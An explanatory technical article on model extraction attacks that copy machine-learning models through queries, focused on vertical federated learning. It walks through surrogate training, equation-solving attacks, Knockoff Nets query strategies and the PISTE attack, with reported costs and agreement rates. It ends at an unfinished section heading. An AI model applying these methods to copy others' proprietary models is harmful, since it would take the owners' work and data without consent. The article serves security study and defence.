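# Model extraction with surrogate models trained on auxiliary data, in vertical federated learning and beyond

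## What is model extraction, and what is there to copy in vertical federated learning?

In model extraction, an attacker copies the behaviour of a machine-learning model without being able to look inside it, using only the ability to send it inputs and see its outputs. The attacker gathers samples, obtains the model's output for each one, and trains its own model to give the same outputs. Researchers call the original the victim model and the copy the surrogate model. A query is one input sent to the victim together with the output it returns. The attacker usually lacks the victim's training data, so it uses auxiliary data, which can come from a public collection, a data broker, or its own files.

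Model extraction usually targets prediction services sold over the internet. Vertical federated learning (VFL) is a less obvious target. In VFL, organisations that hold different features of the same people jointly train one model, and each runs part of it. The parts exchange numbers for every person they process, and a participant can try to use these numbers to copy another participant's part.

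Some other attacks resemble model extraction. An intruder who steals the stored weights copies the parameters directly and doesn't need to train a surrogate. In label inference, a participant tries to learn particular people's private labels, such as whether they defaulted on a loan. In data reconstruction, it tries to learn their private features, such as what they bought. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats extraction as separate from these two attacks, but adds that attackers also train surrogates to obtain labels and features.

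### What counts as a copy

Someone who sees only a network's inputs and outputs cannot determine its exact weights, because many sets of weights produce the same outputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is true of networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer.

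That leaves three realistic goals, listed here from hardest to easiest. $O$ denotes the victim and $\hat O$ the surrogate, and each returns a probability for every class.

- The same function: $\hat O(x) = O(x)$ for every possible input $x$.
- High agreement, which many papers call fidelity. The surrogate should pick the same class as the victim as often as possible on inputs from some chosen distribution $D$, so the attacker maximises $\Pr_{x \sim D}[\arg\max \hat O(x) = \arg\max O(x)]$.
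- High accuracy. The surrogate should pick the true class $y$ as often as possible, whatever the victim does: the attacker maximises $\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}[\arg\max \hat O(x) = y]$.

Reproducing the whole function can take too many queries to be practical. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks of depth two and width $3k$ whose output is non-zero on at most a fraction $p^{-k}$ of all inputs, where $p$ is the number of values one feature can take. An attacker has to find that region by trial, which takes on the order of $p^k$ queries in the worst case. For 8-bit pixels, $p$ is 256, so $k = 4$ already means about 4.3 billion queries. No efficient method can therefore work on every network. Networks trained on real data need not look like this, though, and Jagielski and colleagues recover two-layer networks from high-precision outputs in the same paper.

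A surrogate's accuracy can differ from its agreement with the victim when the victim makes mistakes. Suppose a lender's model predicts whether each of ten customers will repay (R) or default (D), and two attackers each train a surrogate.

| Customer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct | Same as victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | R | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | D | | |
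| Victim | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | R | R | R | 6 of 10 | |
| Surrogate A | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | R | R | R | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Surrogate B | D | R | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | D | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The victim is wrong about four customers. Surrogate A repeats all four errors and makes one more, so it is a poor predictor but a very good copy. Surrogate B would be far more useful to a lender, yet it matches the victim no more often than random guessing would. An attacker who wants a free substitute for a paid service would prefer B. A is better for studying the victim, for example to prepare inputs that will fool it, because an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the original.

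*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023), a paper on commercial prediction services, defines an attack by a query budget $q$ and a target $t$. The attack succeeds if the surrogate reaches agreement $t$ with the victim on a validation set within $q$ queries. A sensible target may be below 100%, because training involves chance and two runs with the same data and settings produce slightly different models. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes an experiment in which the attacker had all of the victim's training data and its training settings, yet the copy agreed with the victim on at most 93.4% of inputs.

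### How a bank and a retailer train one model

A bank has its customers' credit histories, and a retailer has records of what many of the same people buy. The bank wants to predict defaults, and its records of who defaulted serve as labels. In VFL, the party with the labels, here the bank, is called the active party. The retailer, which has features but no labels, is a passive party. Many papers call them the server and the client instead. According to *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), the active party starts the process by defining the task, collecting the labels and recruiting passive parties to supply the features it lacks. It may have no features of its own.

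Before training, the two companies must find their common customers. They use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals which customer IDs appear on both lists and keeps the rest hidden. Both companies then know whose records will be used in training.

Neural-network VFL usually takes the form of split learning, in which the parties divide the layers of one network between them. Each party has a bottom model that turns its own features into an embedding, a vector of numbers. The bank also has a top model that turns the embeddings into a prediction. Let $A$ stand for the bank and $B$ for the retailer, with features $x_A$ and $x_B$ for one shared customer. The forward pass is

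$$h_A = f_A(x_A; \theta_A), \qquad h_B = f_B(x_B; \theta_B),$$

$$\hat y = g(h_A, h_B; \varphi), \qquad L = \ell(\hat y, y).$$

Here $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the bottom models with parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the embeddings, $g$ is the top model with parameters $\varphi$, and the loss $L$ measures how far the prediction $\hat y$ is from the true label $y$. The retailer sends the bank only $h_B$ and keeps the raw shopping data.

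In the backward pass the bank computes how the loss would change with each quantity it can see. It adjusts its own two models and sends the retailer a single vector, the gradient $\partial L / \partial h_B$. The retailer completes the calculation with the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_B} = \left(\frac{\partial h_B}{\partial \theta_B}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_B}, \qquad \theta_B \leftarrow \theta_B - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_B},$$

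where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The bank updates $\varphi$ and $\theta_A$ by the same rule.

For example, suppose the retailer's whole bottom model is a single weight of 0.5 and the customer's feature is 2, so the embedding is 1. The bank never sends the retailer the label, only a gradient of −0.3, which means that a larger embedding would lower the loss. The retailer multiplies this gradient by its feature to get −0.6 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises its weight to 0.56.

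The parties still need each other after training. To score a customer, the bank sends the customer's ID to the retailer, which looks up its record and returns the embedding. The bank then runs the top model. A bank with a good copy of $f_B$ and the shopping data it takes as input could score customers without querying or paying the retailer.

Papers use the names splitVFL and aggVFL differently, so the name alone doesn't show whether a system has a trained top model to copy. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), a widely used survey, calls a system splitVFL if the step that combines the parties' outputs is trainable, and aggVFL if that step is a fixed rule, such as a sum. An aggVFL system in this sense has no trained top model for a passive party to copy. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the two names to distinguish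 systems by whether the active party has features of its own, and its "aggVFL" does contain a trained top model.

Horizontal federated learning, the better-known form, works on another division of the data: the participants hold the same kinds of features about different people, like two hospitals that run the same tests on different patients. Peng, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Federated Learning*, set out the usual procedure. A server sends the complete model to every participant, each participant $m$ trains it on its own $N_m$ samples, and the server averages the results in proportion to the amount of data:

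$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m N_m\, \theta_m^{(t+1)}, \qquad N = \sum_m N_m.$$

Every participant therefore holds a full copy of the model in each round. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) notes that a free-rider can join, download the latest version and leave. An insider has no reason to train a surrogate of a model it already has. In VFL, by contrast, each participant ends up with only one fragment of the model, so it has a reason to attack another participant's fragment.

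### What each party sees and lacks

| | Bank (active party) | Retailer (passive party) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Labels, top model, credit features, its own bottom model | Shopping features, its own bottom model |
| Receives | The retailer's embedding for each shared customer, in training and in use | Customer IDs throughout; gradients for its own embeddings during training |
| Lacks | Shopping features, the retailer's bottom model | Labels, top model, the bank's embeddings |
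| Has reason to copy | The retailer's bottom model $f_B$ | The bank's top model $g$ |

Extraction can therefore run in both directions, but the obstacles differ. The bank already receives the output of the model it wants to copy, but it lacks the matching input. *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from an attack in which the active party queries the system and fits a surrogate to the embeddings it receives. This requires the active party to know the features behind each embedding. In the protocol above, the bank submits only an ID and the retailer fills in the features from its own files, so the bank must have learned some people's shopping data in another way. Yu and colleagues list the attacker's inability to choose the victim's share of the input as a restriction specific to VFL.

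The retailer, by contrast, computes $h_B$ itself, so it fully controls one input of the top model, but it does not see the bank's embedding and may never see a prediction. Some systems return confidence scores to the participants. In those that do not, the retailer's main information about the top model is the gradients, which it receives only during training.

For both directions, much of the literature assumes an honest-but-curious attacker, which follows the protocol but tries to learn more from what it legitimately receives. A malicious attacker may send false embeddings or gradients, at the risk of making the joint model worse and being noticed.

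The two fragments also differ in how much their outputs reveal about the labels. Liu and colleagues estimated this for each layer, on five image datasets with between one and 16 passive parties. The highest estimate in the top model was 13 to 307 times the highest in the bottom models, and the ratio grew with the number of passive parties. This suggests that a bottom model mostly condenses features, and the top model connects them to the labels. Part of the gap arises because the top model receives every party's embeddings, while a bottom model receives only one party's columns.

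The proof that accompanies these measurements adds little. Liu and colleagues try to prove that information about the labels rises from layer to layer by assuming that a layer's output contains everything its input could reveal about the label. But if the layer computes its output from its input by a fixed rule, as layers normally do in use, the claimed inequality becomes an equality, so the information stays the same. The measured rise within a model probably reflects how easily an estimator can read the label from a layer. That is still relevant to a thief, because a retailer that copies the top model gets the part in which the label is easy to read.

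### Measuring a copy of one part

A stolen bottom model predicts nothing by itself, so researchers put the surrogate in the victim's place, leave the rest of the pipeline as it was, and look at the final predictions. Suppose the bank has trained a surrogate $\hat f_B$ of the retailer's bottom model. For test customer $i$, the original pipeline and the pipeline with the surrogate predict

$$\hat y_i = \arg\max\, g\big(h_{A,i},\, f_B(x_{B,i})\big), \qquad \tilde y_i = \arg\max\, g\big(h_{A,i},\, \hat f_B(x_{B,i})\big).$$

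Over $n$ test customers, stealing accuracy (S-ACC) and agreement (AGR) are

$$\text{S-ACC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\tilde y_i = y_i], \qquad \text{AGR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\tilde y_i = \hat y_i],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a copied top model the definitions are the same, with $\hat g$ in place of $g$ and the genuine bottom models in front of it.

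Zhang, Yan and colleagues report both measures for unprotected systems in *Model Rake* (2025), a paper about a defence. They divided the columns of each dataset equally among four passive parties and gave the labels to a server. They trained on 70% of the rows, let the attacker use another 10% as auxiliary data, and tested on the remaining 20%. On Covertype, a public table with 54 features and seven classes, the original pipeline classified 80.41% of the test samples correctly and the surrogate pipeline 78.99%. The two agreed on 93.08%.

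The accuracies of the two pipelines can differ by at most $1 - \text{AGR}$, because one can be right where the other is wrong only on samples for which their predictions differ. On Covertype, this limit was 6.92 percentage points, and the actual gap was 1.42. Equal accuracy does not imply high agreement, however. Two pipelines that are each right on 80% of the samples may agree on as few as 60% of them if they err on different ones.

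High agreement can also be weak evidence of a good copy, because two accurate pipelines must agree on most samples. On a table for telling two types of rice apart, the same experiment reached 99.23% agreement, well above the 93.4% that retraining with the victim's own data had reached in the older experiment. But the original pipeline was right on 98.98% of samples and the surrogate pipeline on 98.72%, so they had to agree on at least 97.7%. On Covertype the corresponding minimum is 59.4%, which makes the 93.08% agreement there more impressive. The attacker also had an advantage over someone copying a whole model, because it kept the original top model and copied only the part that feeds into it.

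### The attacker's data

Li and colleagues sort the data an attacker may have into three classes. They study split federated learning, which is not strictly VFL because the clients hold the labels as well as the features, but the classes also apply to VFL.

Random noise is easy to generate and requires no knowledge of the victim's field. It suits a participant that joins without contributing data, or one whose only real data are so unlike the victim's that they would hurt the attack more than help it. In VFL, a retailer can readily use noise by passing random numbers through its own bottom model or sending them to the bank as an embedding, but a bank that can submit only customer IDs cannot make the retailer process noise.

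Natural auxiliary data are real samples from elsewhere. Li and colleagues' example is CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, used against a model trained on the ten different classes of CIFAR-10. For the bank, it might be another shop's purchase records. Other papers use "auxiliary" for data much closer to the victim's. In *URVFL* (2024), a paper on data reconstruction, the attacker has samples that don't overlap with the training data but follow a similar distribution, and each sample includes every party's features and the label. The 10% of rows in the Covertype experiment come from the same table as the training set. Data from a different population or subject are called out-of-distribution, and a result obtained with part of the victim's own table can't be assumed to hold for such data.

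An attacker is strongest when it holds a subset of the training data, though strictly speaking this is no longer auxiliary data. Such a subset is especially useful to the active party because the parties' customer records are aligned. If the bank learns the shopping records of a few hundred shared customers, through a leak or an earlier business arrangement, it can pair each record with the latest embedding it received for that customer during normal training. It can then train the surrogate on these pairs without sending any unusual queries.

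## How does an attacker copy a model using only its own data and the model's answers?

In its basic form, the attack targets a complete model that one company runs as a paid service. The attacker has the same access as any customer. It sends the model its own inputs $x_i$, stores each answer $O(x_i)$, and trains the surrogate on the pairs $(x_i, O(x_i))$. It treats the answers as correct labels, so the inputs need no labels of their own.

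Labels are often the expensive part of a training set. A company building a classifier for bird species, for example, has to pay people who can tell the species apart. The attacker avoids this cost by using the victim model's answers as labels. The model returns an answer for almost any photograph, even one of a teapot. If it answers "sparrow", the label is wrong but still useful, because the attacker is trying to reproduce the model's responses.

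The stored answers show only how the victim behaves on the queried inputs. On all other inputs, the attacker can only hope that the surrogate generalises as the victim does. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether, for example, querying a bird classifier with images of teapots works well enough to copy it.

### Probabilities and labels as answers

Some services return a soft answer, a probability $p_k$ for each of $K$ classes. Others return a hard answer, only the label of the most probable class. Let $q_k$ be the surrogate's probability for class $k$. With soft answers, the attacker usually minimises the cross-entropy

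$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log q_k = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the victim, so minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. The minimum is at $q = p$. With a hard answer $k^* = \arg\max_k p_k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log q_{k^*},$$

which keeps falling as $q_{k^*}$ approaches 1, however unsure the victim was.

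Suppose a lender's model predicts whether a customer will pay on time, pay late or default. The surrogate computes one raw score for each of these classes, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent moves each score in proportion to the target probability minus the surrogate's current probability for that class.

| | On time | Late | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
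| Victim's probabilities | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Surrogate's current probabilities | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Change from the soft answer | −0.05 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Change from the label "on time" | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The soft answer moves all three scores in the right direction. The label lowers "late" as much as "default", although the surrogate's score for "late" is already too low, and it raises "on time", which is already too high. The attacker can still extract the model from labels, but needs more queries to correct these errors, using similar customers for whom the victim returns "late" to find where the victim's prediction changes.

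### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked simpler models, for which they could often calculate the parameters directly. A logistic regression with $d$ features returns the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

Each query gives one linear equation, and there are $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ random queries are almost always enough. With a single feature, two queries suffice. If the service returns 0.269 for $x = 0$, the left-hand side is −1, so $\beta = -1$. If it returns 0.731 for $x = 1$, then $w + \beta = 1$, so $w = 2$.

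Decision trees have no such equation. The confidence value for each path through the tree depends on the training records that followed that path, so the value can identify the path. Tramèr's team varied the inputs and used these values to trace the branches.

On Amazon's service, the attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds for one logistic regression, and 1,485 queries and 149 seconds for another. On BigML, a smaller provider, copying two decision trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Each copy matched its victim on every input tested. BigML charged a minimum of $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so copying the larger tree would have cost between $0.40 and $20. The researchers had trained the victim models in their own accounts, but the services returned the same answers any customer would have received.

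Even with the confidence values hidden as a countermeasure, Tramèr and colleagues could build copies that matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Copying image classifiers with unrelated photographs

Equation-solving requires the attacker to know the type of model, and the model to have few parameters. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried Tramèr's approach on deep image classifiers and got copies no better than chance. They trained a surrogate instead, and assumed that the attacker didn't know the victim's architecture, its training data or what its output classes meant.

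The attack resembles knowledge distillation, in which an engineer trains a small network to imitate a larger one. But the engineer normally has the large network's training data, the true labels and the raw scores behind its probabilities, while the attacker has only its own images and the probabilities the model returns.

The four victim models classified general objects (Caltech256), bird species (CUBS200), indoor scenes (Indoor67) and stages of diabetic eye disease (Diabetic5). All were ResNet-34 networks, a standard 34-layer image architecture. The attacker queried them with 60,000 photographs drawn at random from either of two public collections, ILSVRC (1.2 million images in 1,000 categories) or a 550,000-image part of OpenImages, and ignored the photographs' labels. The table gives accuracy in percent on the victim's test images, with a column for a surrogate that used the victim's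 own training images as queries.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate, victim's images | Surrogate, ILSVRC | Surrogate, OpenImages | Victim's classes also in ILSVRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 75.4 | 73.6 | 42% |
| CUBS200 | 76.5 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 1% |
| Indoor67 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 15% |
| Diabetic5 | 58.1 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 47.0 | 0% |

The surrogate for the bird classifier kept 89% of the victim's accuracy, although only 1% of the victim's species were categories in ILSVRC. A plausible reason is that the victim's 200 probabilities for a photograph of something else still depend on the colours, textures and shapes it uses to tell birds apart. On Caltech256, the surrogate trained on the victim's own images beat the victim. Orekondy and colleagues attribute this to the soft answers, which discourage a network from memorising single labels.

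In the eye-disease test, the surrogate kept 82% of the victim's accuracy, but that figure overstates its success. The test set had equal numbers of images in five classes, so random guessing would score 20%. The surrogate kept 73% of the victim's improvement over guessing.

Even with "unrelated" data, the attacker had an advantage. The victim and surrogate both started from weights trained on ImageNet, the collection behind ILSVRC, so they shared many visual features before the first query. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show how faithfully the surrogates reproduced the victims' mistakes.

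Orekondy's team also copied a commercial service that returns facial characteristics. The service returned nothing for images without a face, so they queried it with two collections of face images instead of arbitrary photographs. They estimate that a reasonable copy cost as little as $30.

### Labels only, and a different architecture

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The results held up for Caltech256 and CUBS200, where the surrogates reached 97% and about 92% of the victims' accuracy, but on the eye-disease task the surrogate reached only 75% of the victim's accuracy. They also attacked two victims of their own. The surrogate for a traffic-sign classifier reached 94.8% test accuracy, compared with the victim's 98.1%. The surrogate for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in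 ten classes, reached 88.2%, compared with the victim's 94.6%.

The attack became weaker when the victim returned only labels, when the attacker's photographs were less varied, and when the two networks had different architectures. On CIFAR-10, returning only labels cut the surrogate's accuracy from 88.2% to 53.6%. The loss was much smaller in the original experiments, where label-only surrogates on Caltech256 kept 76 to 84% of the accuracy that full answers gave. The number of classes may explain part of the difference, because a label chosen from 256 classes can carry up to 8 bits of information, and one chosen from ten at most 3.3. Even partial or rounded probabilities help the attacker a great deal. On Caltech256, the two highest probabilities were enough to recover 91% of the full-answer accuracy, and probabilities rounded to two decimals recovered 99%.

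Later results suggest that the label-only figure for CIFAR-10 reflects a weakness of that particular attack. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, list another attack that used labels for 30,000 unrelated photographs and reached 83.06%, compared with 92.18% for the victim. In their own evaluation, where the victim returned only a label, they trained three CIFAR-10 victims and attacked each in 180 configurations, varying the surrogate, the data, the number of queries and the method of choosing them.

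With 5,000 queries from CINIC-10, a related image collection, a ResNet-18 surrogate agreed with the three victims on 79 to 84% of test images. With 45,000 queries, fewer than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set, agreement rose to between 88 and 92%. Generated images gave worse results. So withholding the probabilities doesn't protect a small image classifier from an attacker with suitable photographs.

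Studies disagree about whether it matters that the surrogate's architecture matches the target's. Orekondy's team found that a ResNet-34 could copy a VGG-16, an older design, about as well as it copied another ResNet-34, and that larger surrogates did better. Atli's team found that a mismatch made the copy worse.

Oliynyk and colleagues suggest choosing a surrogate that suits the attacker's data rather than one that matches the victim's architecture. In one comparison, the attacker queried a ResNet-34 victim with the victim's own training images. With 1,000 queries, a smaller ResNet-18 surrogate reached 82.5% agreement with the victim, while a ResNet-34 surrogate reached 78.7%. With 45,000 queries, they reached 93.4% and 93.5%, respectively.

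Starting weights can matter more than architecture. In the same evaluation, the researchers trained a small surrogate without pre-training on 45,000 generated images. It agreed with a ResNet-34 victim on 68.3% of test images when the victim also had no pre-training, but on only 51.0% when the victim was pre-trained. The gap shrank to about one percentage point when the queries were the victim's own training images.

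### Choosing which inputs to send

An attacker with more inputs than it can afford to query can let the surrogate help choose among them. It queries a small random set, trains a first surrogate, and runs this surrogate on all the remaining inputs, which costs nothing in queries. Then it sends the victim the inputs on which the surrogate is least certain, retrains, and repeats. Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty:

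$$H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k.$$

The entropy of the surrogate's prediction is 0.11 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and 1.08 for (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), close to the three-class maximum of 1.10. The victim's answer to the first input will probably match what the surrogate already predicts. The second input probably lies near a boundary between classes, where an answer can change the surrogate much more.

This method, called active learning, can save many queries. Oliynyk's team tested it on a pool of 45,000 generated images. For the ResNet-34 victim without pre-training, 10,000 chosen queries gave 78.6% agreement, slightly more than the 77.3% from querying the whole pool. The pre-trained ResNet-34 showed the same pattern, but the smallest victim did not. With budgets of 1,000 and 5,000 queries, active learning sometimes did worse than random choice, possibly because the first surrogate was too poor to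 rank the images. Some of these differences may be noise, since agreement under random choice against the pre-trained victim fell from 72.1% to 69.2% as the budget grew from 5,000 to 20,000, when more data should have helped.

Uncertainty is a poor guide when most of the pool is irrelevant. A bird classifier may be unsure about a photograph of a lorry simply because it isn't a bird. Orekondy's team therefore did nearly the opposite and favoured photographs on which the victim was confident. Their program used the category labels of the attacker's own collection. It picked a category, queried some of its images and computed a reward $r_t$, such as the victim's highest probability minus its second highest. Leaving aside the tree in which the program arranged the categories, it updated the preference score $H_t(z)$ of the chosen category $z$ by

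$$H_{t+1}(z) = H_t(z) + \alpha\,(r_t - \bar r_t)\,(1 - \pi_t(z)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size, $\bar r_t$ the recent average reward and $\pi_t(z)$ the probability of picking $z$. Categories with above-average rewards came up more often. Two further rewards favoured variety among the predicted classes and images on which surrogate and victim disagreed.

Adaptive choice greatly reduced the number of queries only when the pool contained the victim's training images along with 2.2 million others. The bird surrogate then needed 10,000 queries to reach an accuracy that required 60,000 with random choice. With ILSVRC alone as the pool, adaptive choice raised the bird surrogate's final accuracy from 68.0% to 69.7% but lowered the eye-disease surrogate's from 47.7% to 44.6%. The eye-disease victim assigned high confidence to its answers for every image, so its confidence could not help the attacker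 choose which images to query.

Researchers still use this attack as a benchmark. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) tests Knockoff Nets, with adaptive query selection and a reward based on the surrogate's loss, alongside plain training on the probabilities the victim returns. Its attacker starts with 20% of the dataset that the victim's training data came from, which is much easier than starting with unrelated photographs.

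### Which victims are easier to copy

Surrogates reproduce a victim's correct predictions far better than its mistakes. Let $a$ be the victim's accuracy, $c$ the share of its correct predictions that the surrogate repeats, and $m$ the share of its mistakes that the surrogate repeats. Then

$$\text{AGR} = a\,c + (1 - a)\,m.$$

For the ResNet-34 victim without pre-training, Oliynyk and colleagues measured $a = 93.61\%$, $c = 98.44\%$ and $m = 21.13\%$, which gives 93.5% agreement. The attacker had 45,000 of the victim's training images and used the same architecture. For the other two victims, $m$ was 44% and 51%, and $c$ was at least 94.8%.

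If $c$ and $m$ stay the same, a more accurate victim is easier to copy, because it makes fewer of the mistakes that surrogates fail to reproduce. Oliynyk's team describe the victim's accuracy as a limit on agreement, but it is only a rough guide. In their own results, a ResNet-34 surrogate agreed with the smallest victim on 91.95% of test images, although that victim was right on only 91.76%.

*SECURITYNET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and broader study, collected 910 image classifiers published by others and attacked some of them using full probabilities. It found the opposite trend among models tuned for high performance, where the more accurate ones were harder to copy, though more accurate models were easier to copy among weaker ones from security research. The formula allows for both trends, since $c$ can fall if accurate victims also compute more complicated functions.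 Three victims trained on a single dataset are too few to show which effect is generally stronger.

The 2023 study also gives reason for caution about attacks that researchers test only on victims they trained themselves. In well-known papers on attacks of this kind, victims trained on CIFAR-100 averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the tuned public models. Extraction was also ineffective against a public network with 145 million parameters. The largest victims in the 2025 evaluation had about 21 million parameters, so its better results don't show that newer attacks would succeed against the larger network.

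## How can the party that holds the labels copy another party's model?

The bank in the running example wants a substitute for the retailer's bottom model $f_B$. If it knows the shopping features behind some of the embeddings it receives, it can fit a surrogate directly. Otherwise, it has to infer how $f_B$ behaves from the top model and the embeddings of customers whose shopping data it has never seen.

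### Fitting a surrogate to known inputs and embeddings

The direct attack is called PISTE, after *Finding the PISTE* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Zhang and colleagues describe it in *Model Rake* and use it to test their defence. The bank follows the protocol throughout and attacks after training has ended.

1. It obtains auxiliary samples $x_{B,1}, \dots, x_{B,n}$ that contain the retailer's features.
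2. It gets the retailer's bottom model to process them and stores each embedding $h_{B,i} = f_B(x_{B,i})$.
3. It trains a surrogate $\hat f_B$ on the pairs $(x_{B,i}, h_{B,i})$.
4. It connects the surrogate to the top model it already has.

Step 3 is a least-squares fit:

$$\hat\theta_B = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| \hat f_B(x_{B,i};\, \theta) - h_{B,i} \right\|_2^2 .$$

The bank needs no labels to train the surrogate, because the retailer's embeddings are the targets. If the fit is good, each number in the surrogate's embedding has the same meaning as the corresponding number in the retailer's, so the top model can use the surrogate's embedding without retraining.

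The attack works best on a finished model, because training changes the function that the surrogate is meant to copy. In the earlier example with a single weight, one training step raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.56, so the embedding of a customer whose feature is 2 rose from 1 to 1.12. A surrogate fitted to pairs recorded at different stages of training would not exactly match the model at any of those stages.

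Embeddings give an attacker much more information than final predictions do. Suppose the retailer's bottom model is linear and turns three features into an embedding of 16 numbers, so it has 16 × (3 + 1) = 64 parameters. Each pair gives 16 equations, so four pairs are enough to solve for all 64, as long as the four customers' features don't all lie in one plane. A predicted probability of default is only one number per customer, and it also depends on the bank's own features.

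The top model also discards information. If it just adds the two numbers in a short embedding, the embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3) lead to the same prediction. The bank can tell these two customers apart because it sees their embeddings, but someone who sees only the predictions can't.

In practice bottom models are rarely linear, so the attacker has to train the surrogate by gradient descent. The bottom models in *Model Rake* were fully connected networks with three layers. Besides the Covertype and rice tables, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two others with no defence in place. On SUSY, a physics table with 18 features and two classes, the original pipeline classified 79.97% of test samples correctly and the surrogate pipeline 79.84%, and the two gave the same prediction on 97.67%. On a table about customers leaving a bank, the original pipeline's accuracy was 86.72% and the surrogate's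 was 86.29%, with the same prediction on 97.14% of samples.

The attacker doesn't have to guess the depth of the bottom model. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a surrogate with five layers instead of three, agreement on Covertype rose from 93.08% to 98.69%.

The bottom models were small functions, and the attacker had plenty of data. On the rice table, each bottom model took only two or three of the 11 features, and the attacker had about 1,800 rows to learn each one from. On Covertype, it had about 60,000 rows.

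### Where the pairs could come from

The main objection to PISTE concerns its second step. In *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags (2022) describe prediction as something all the parties compute together for each target record. The bank submits only the record's ID, so it receives $h_B$ without seeing or choosing the shopping features that produced it.

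Researchers who designed other attacks on split learning assume this limit. Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, rule out sending the attacker's own samples through the other party's model, because that party would notice. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, assume that the server can't feed chosen inputs to the client's model and observe the outputs. The high agreement in *Model Rake* therefore shows what happens once an attacker has the pairs, without showing that a real active party could get them.

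The bank could buy shopping records from a data broker for some of the customers it shares with the retailer, then pair each customer's records with the embedding it receives when it scores that customer. But the purchased columns must resemble the ones the retailer uses. If the retailer's model takes 40 features and the bank has bought ten of them, the surrogate can reproduce only the part of the embedding that those ten predict.

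Errors in the purchased data also affect the fit. Suppose the retailer's model is a single weight of 0.5, and the purchased values equal the retailer's values plus independent random errors with a quarter of their variance. With many pairs, least squares then gives a weight of

$$0.5 \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4,$$

and more pairs won't bring it back to 0.5. This is a worse copy of the retailer's function, although it may still suit the bank. If the bank plans to score future customers from equally inaccurate purchased records, 0.4 is the weight that best predicts their embeddings from those records.

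The bank also can't check that the retailer used the values the bank bought. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) criticises existing VFL systems for lacking a way to audit whether the party supplying the data performs its part of the inference correctly. A dishonest party can change its data or its model. Even an honest retailer may have updated a customer's record since the broker copied it.

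Unmatched samples are less useful here. After private set intersection, the bank may have shopping records for people who don't appear in the retailer's files. The retailer can't look up their features, so it has no embedding to return. But if the bank knows whether these people repaid their loans, it can use their records as labelled auxiliary data in the attacks below, which don't need pairs.

The objection disappears if the retailer's interface accepts features as input. A bank might want this for new applicants who have no record at the retailer. The bank could then choose any inputs, and the attack would become ordinary model extraction, except that queries would return embeddings instead of labels. But this arrangement removes much of the reason for using VFL, because a bank that can supply the shopping features itself needs only the retailer's model, not its data.

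PISTE is therefore most plausible when the bank can learn the features of a moderate number of shared customers. The number needed depends on the size and shape of the bottom model. Four were enough in the linear example, but there is no such simple count for a neural network. VENOM, a newer attack by Zhang and colleagues, also uses information about which embeddings lie close together.

### Training a surrogate through the top model

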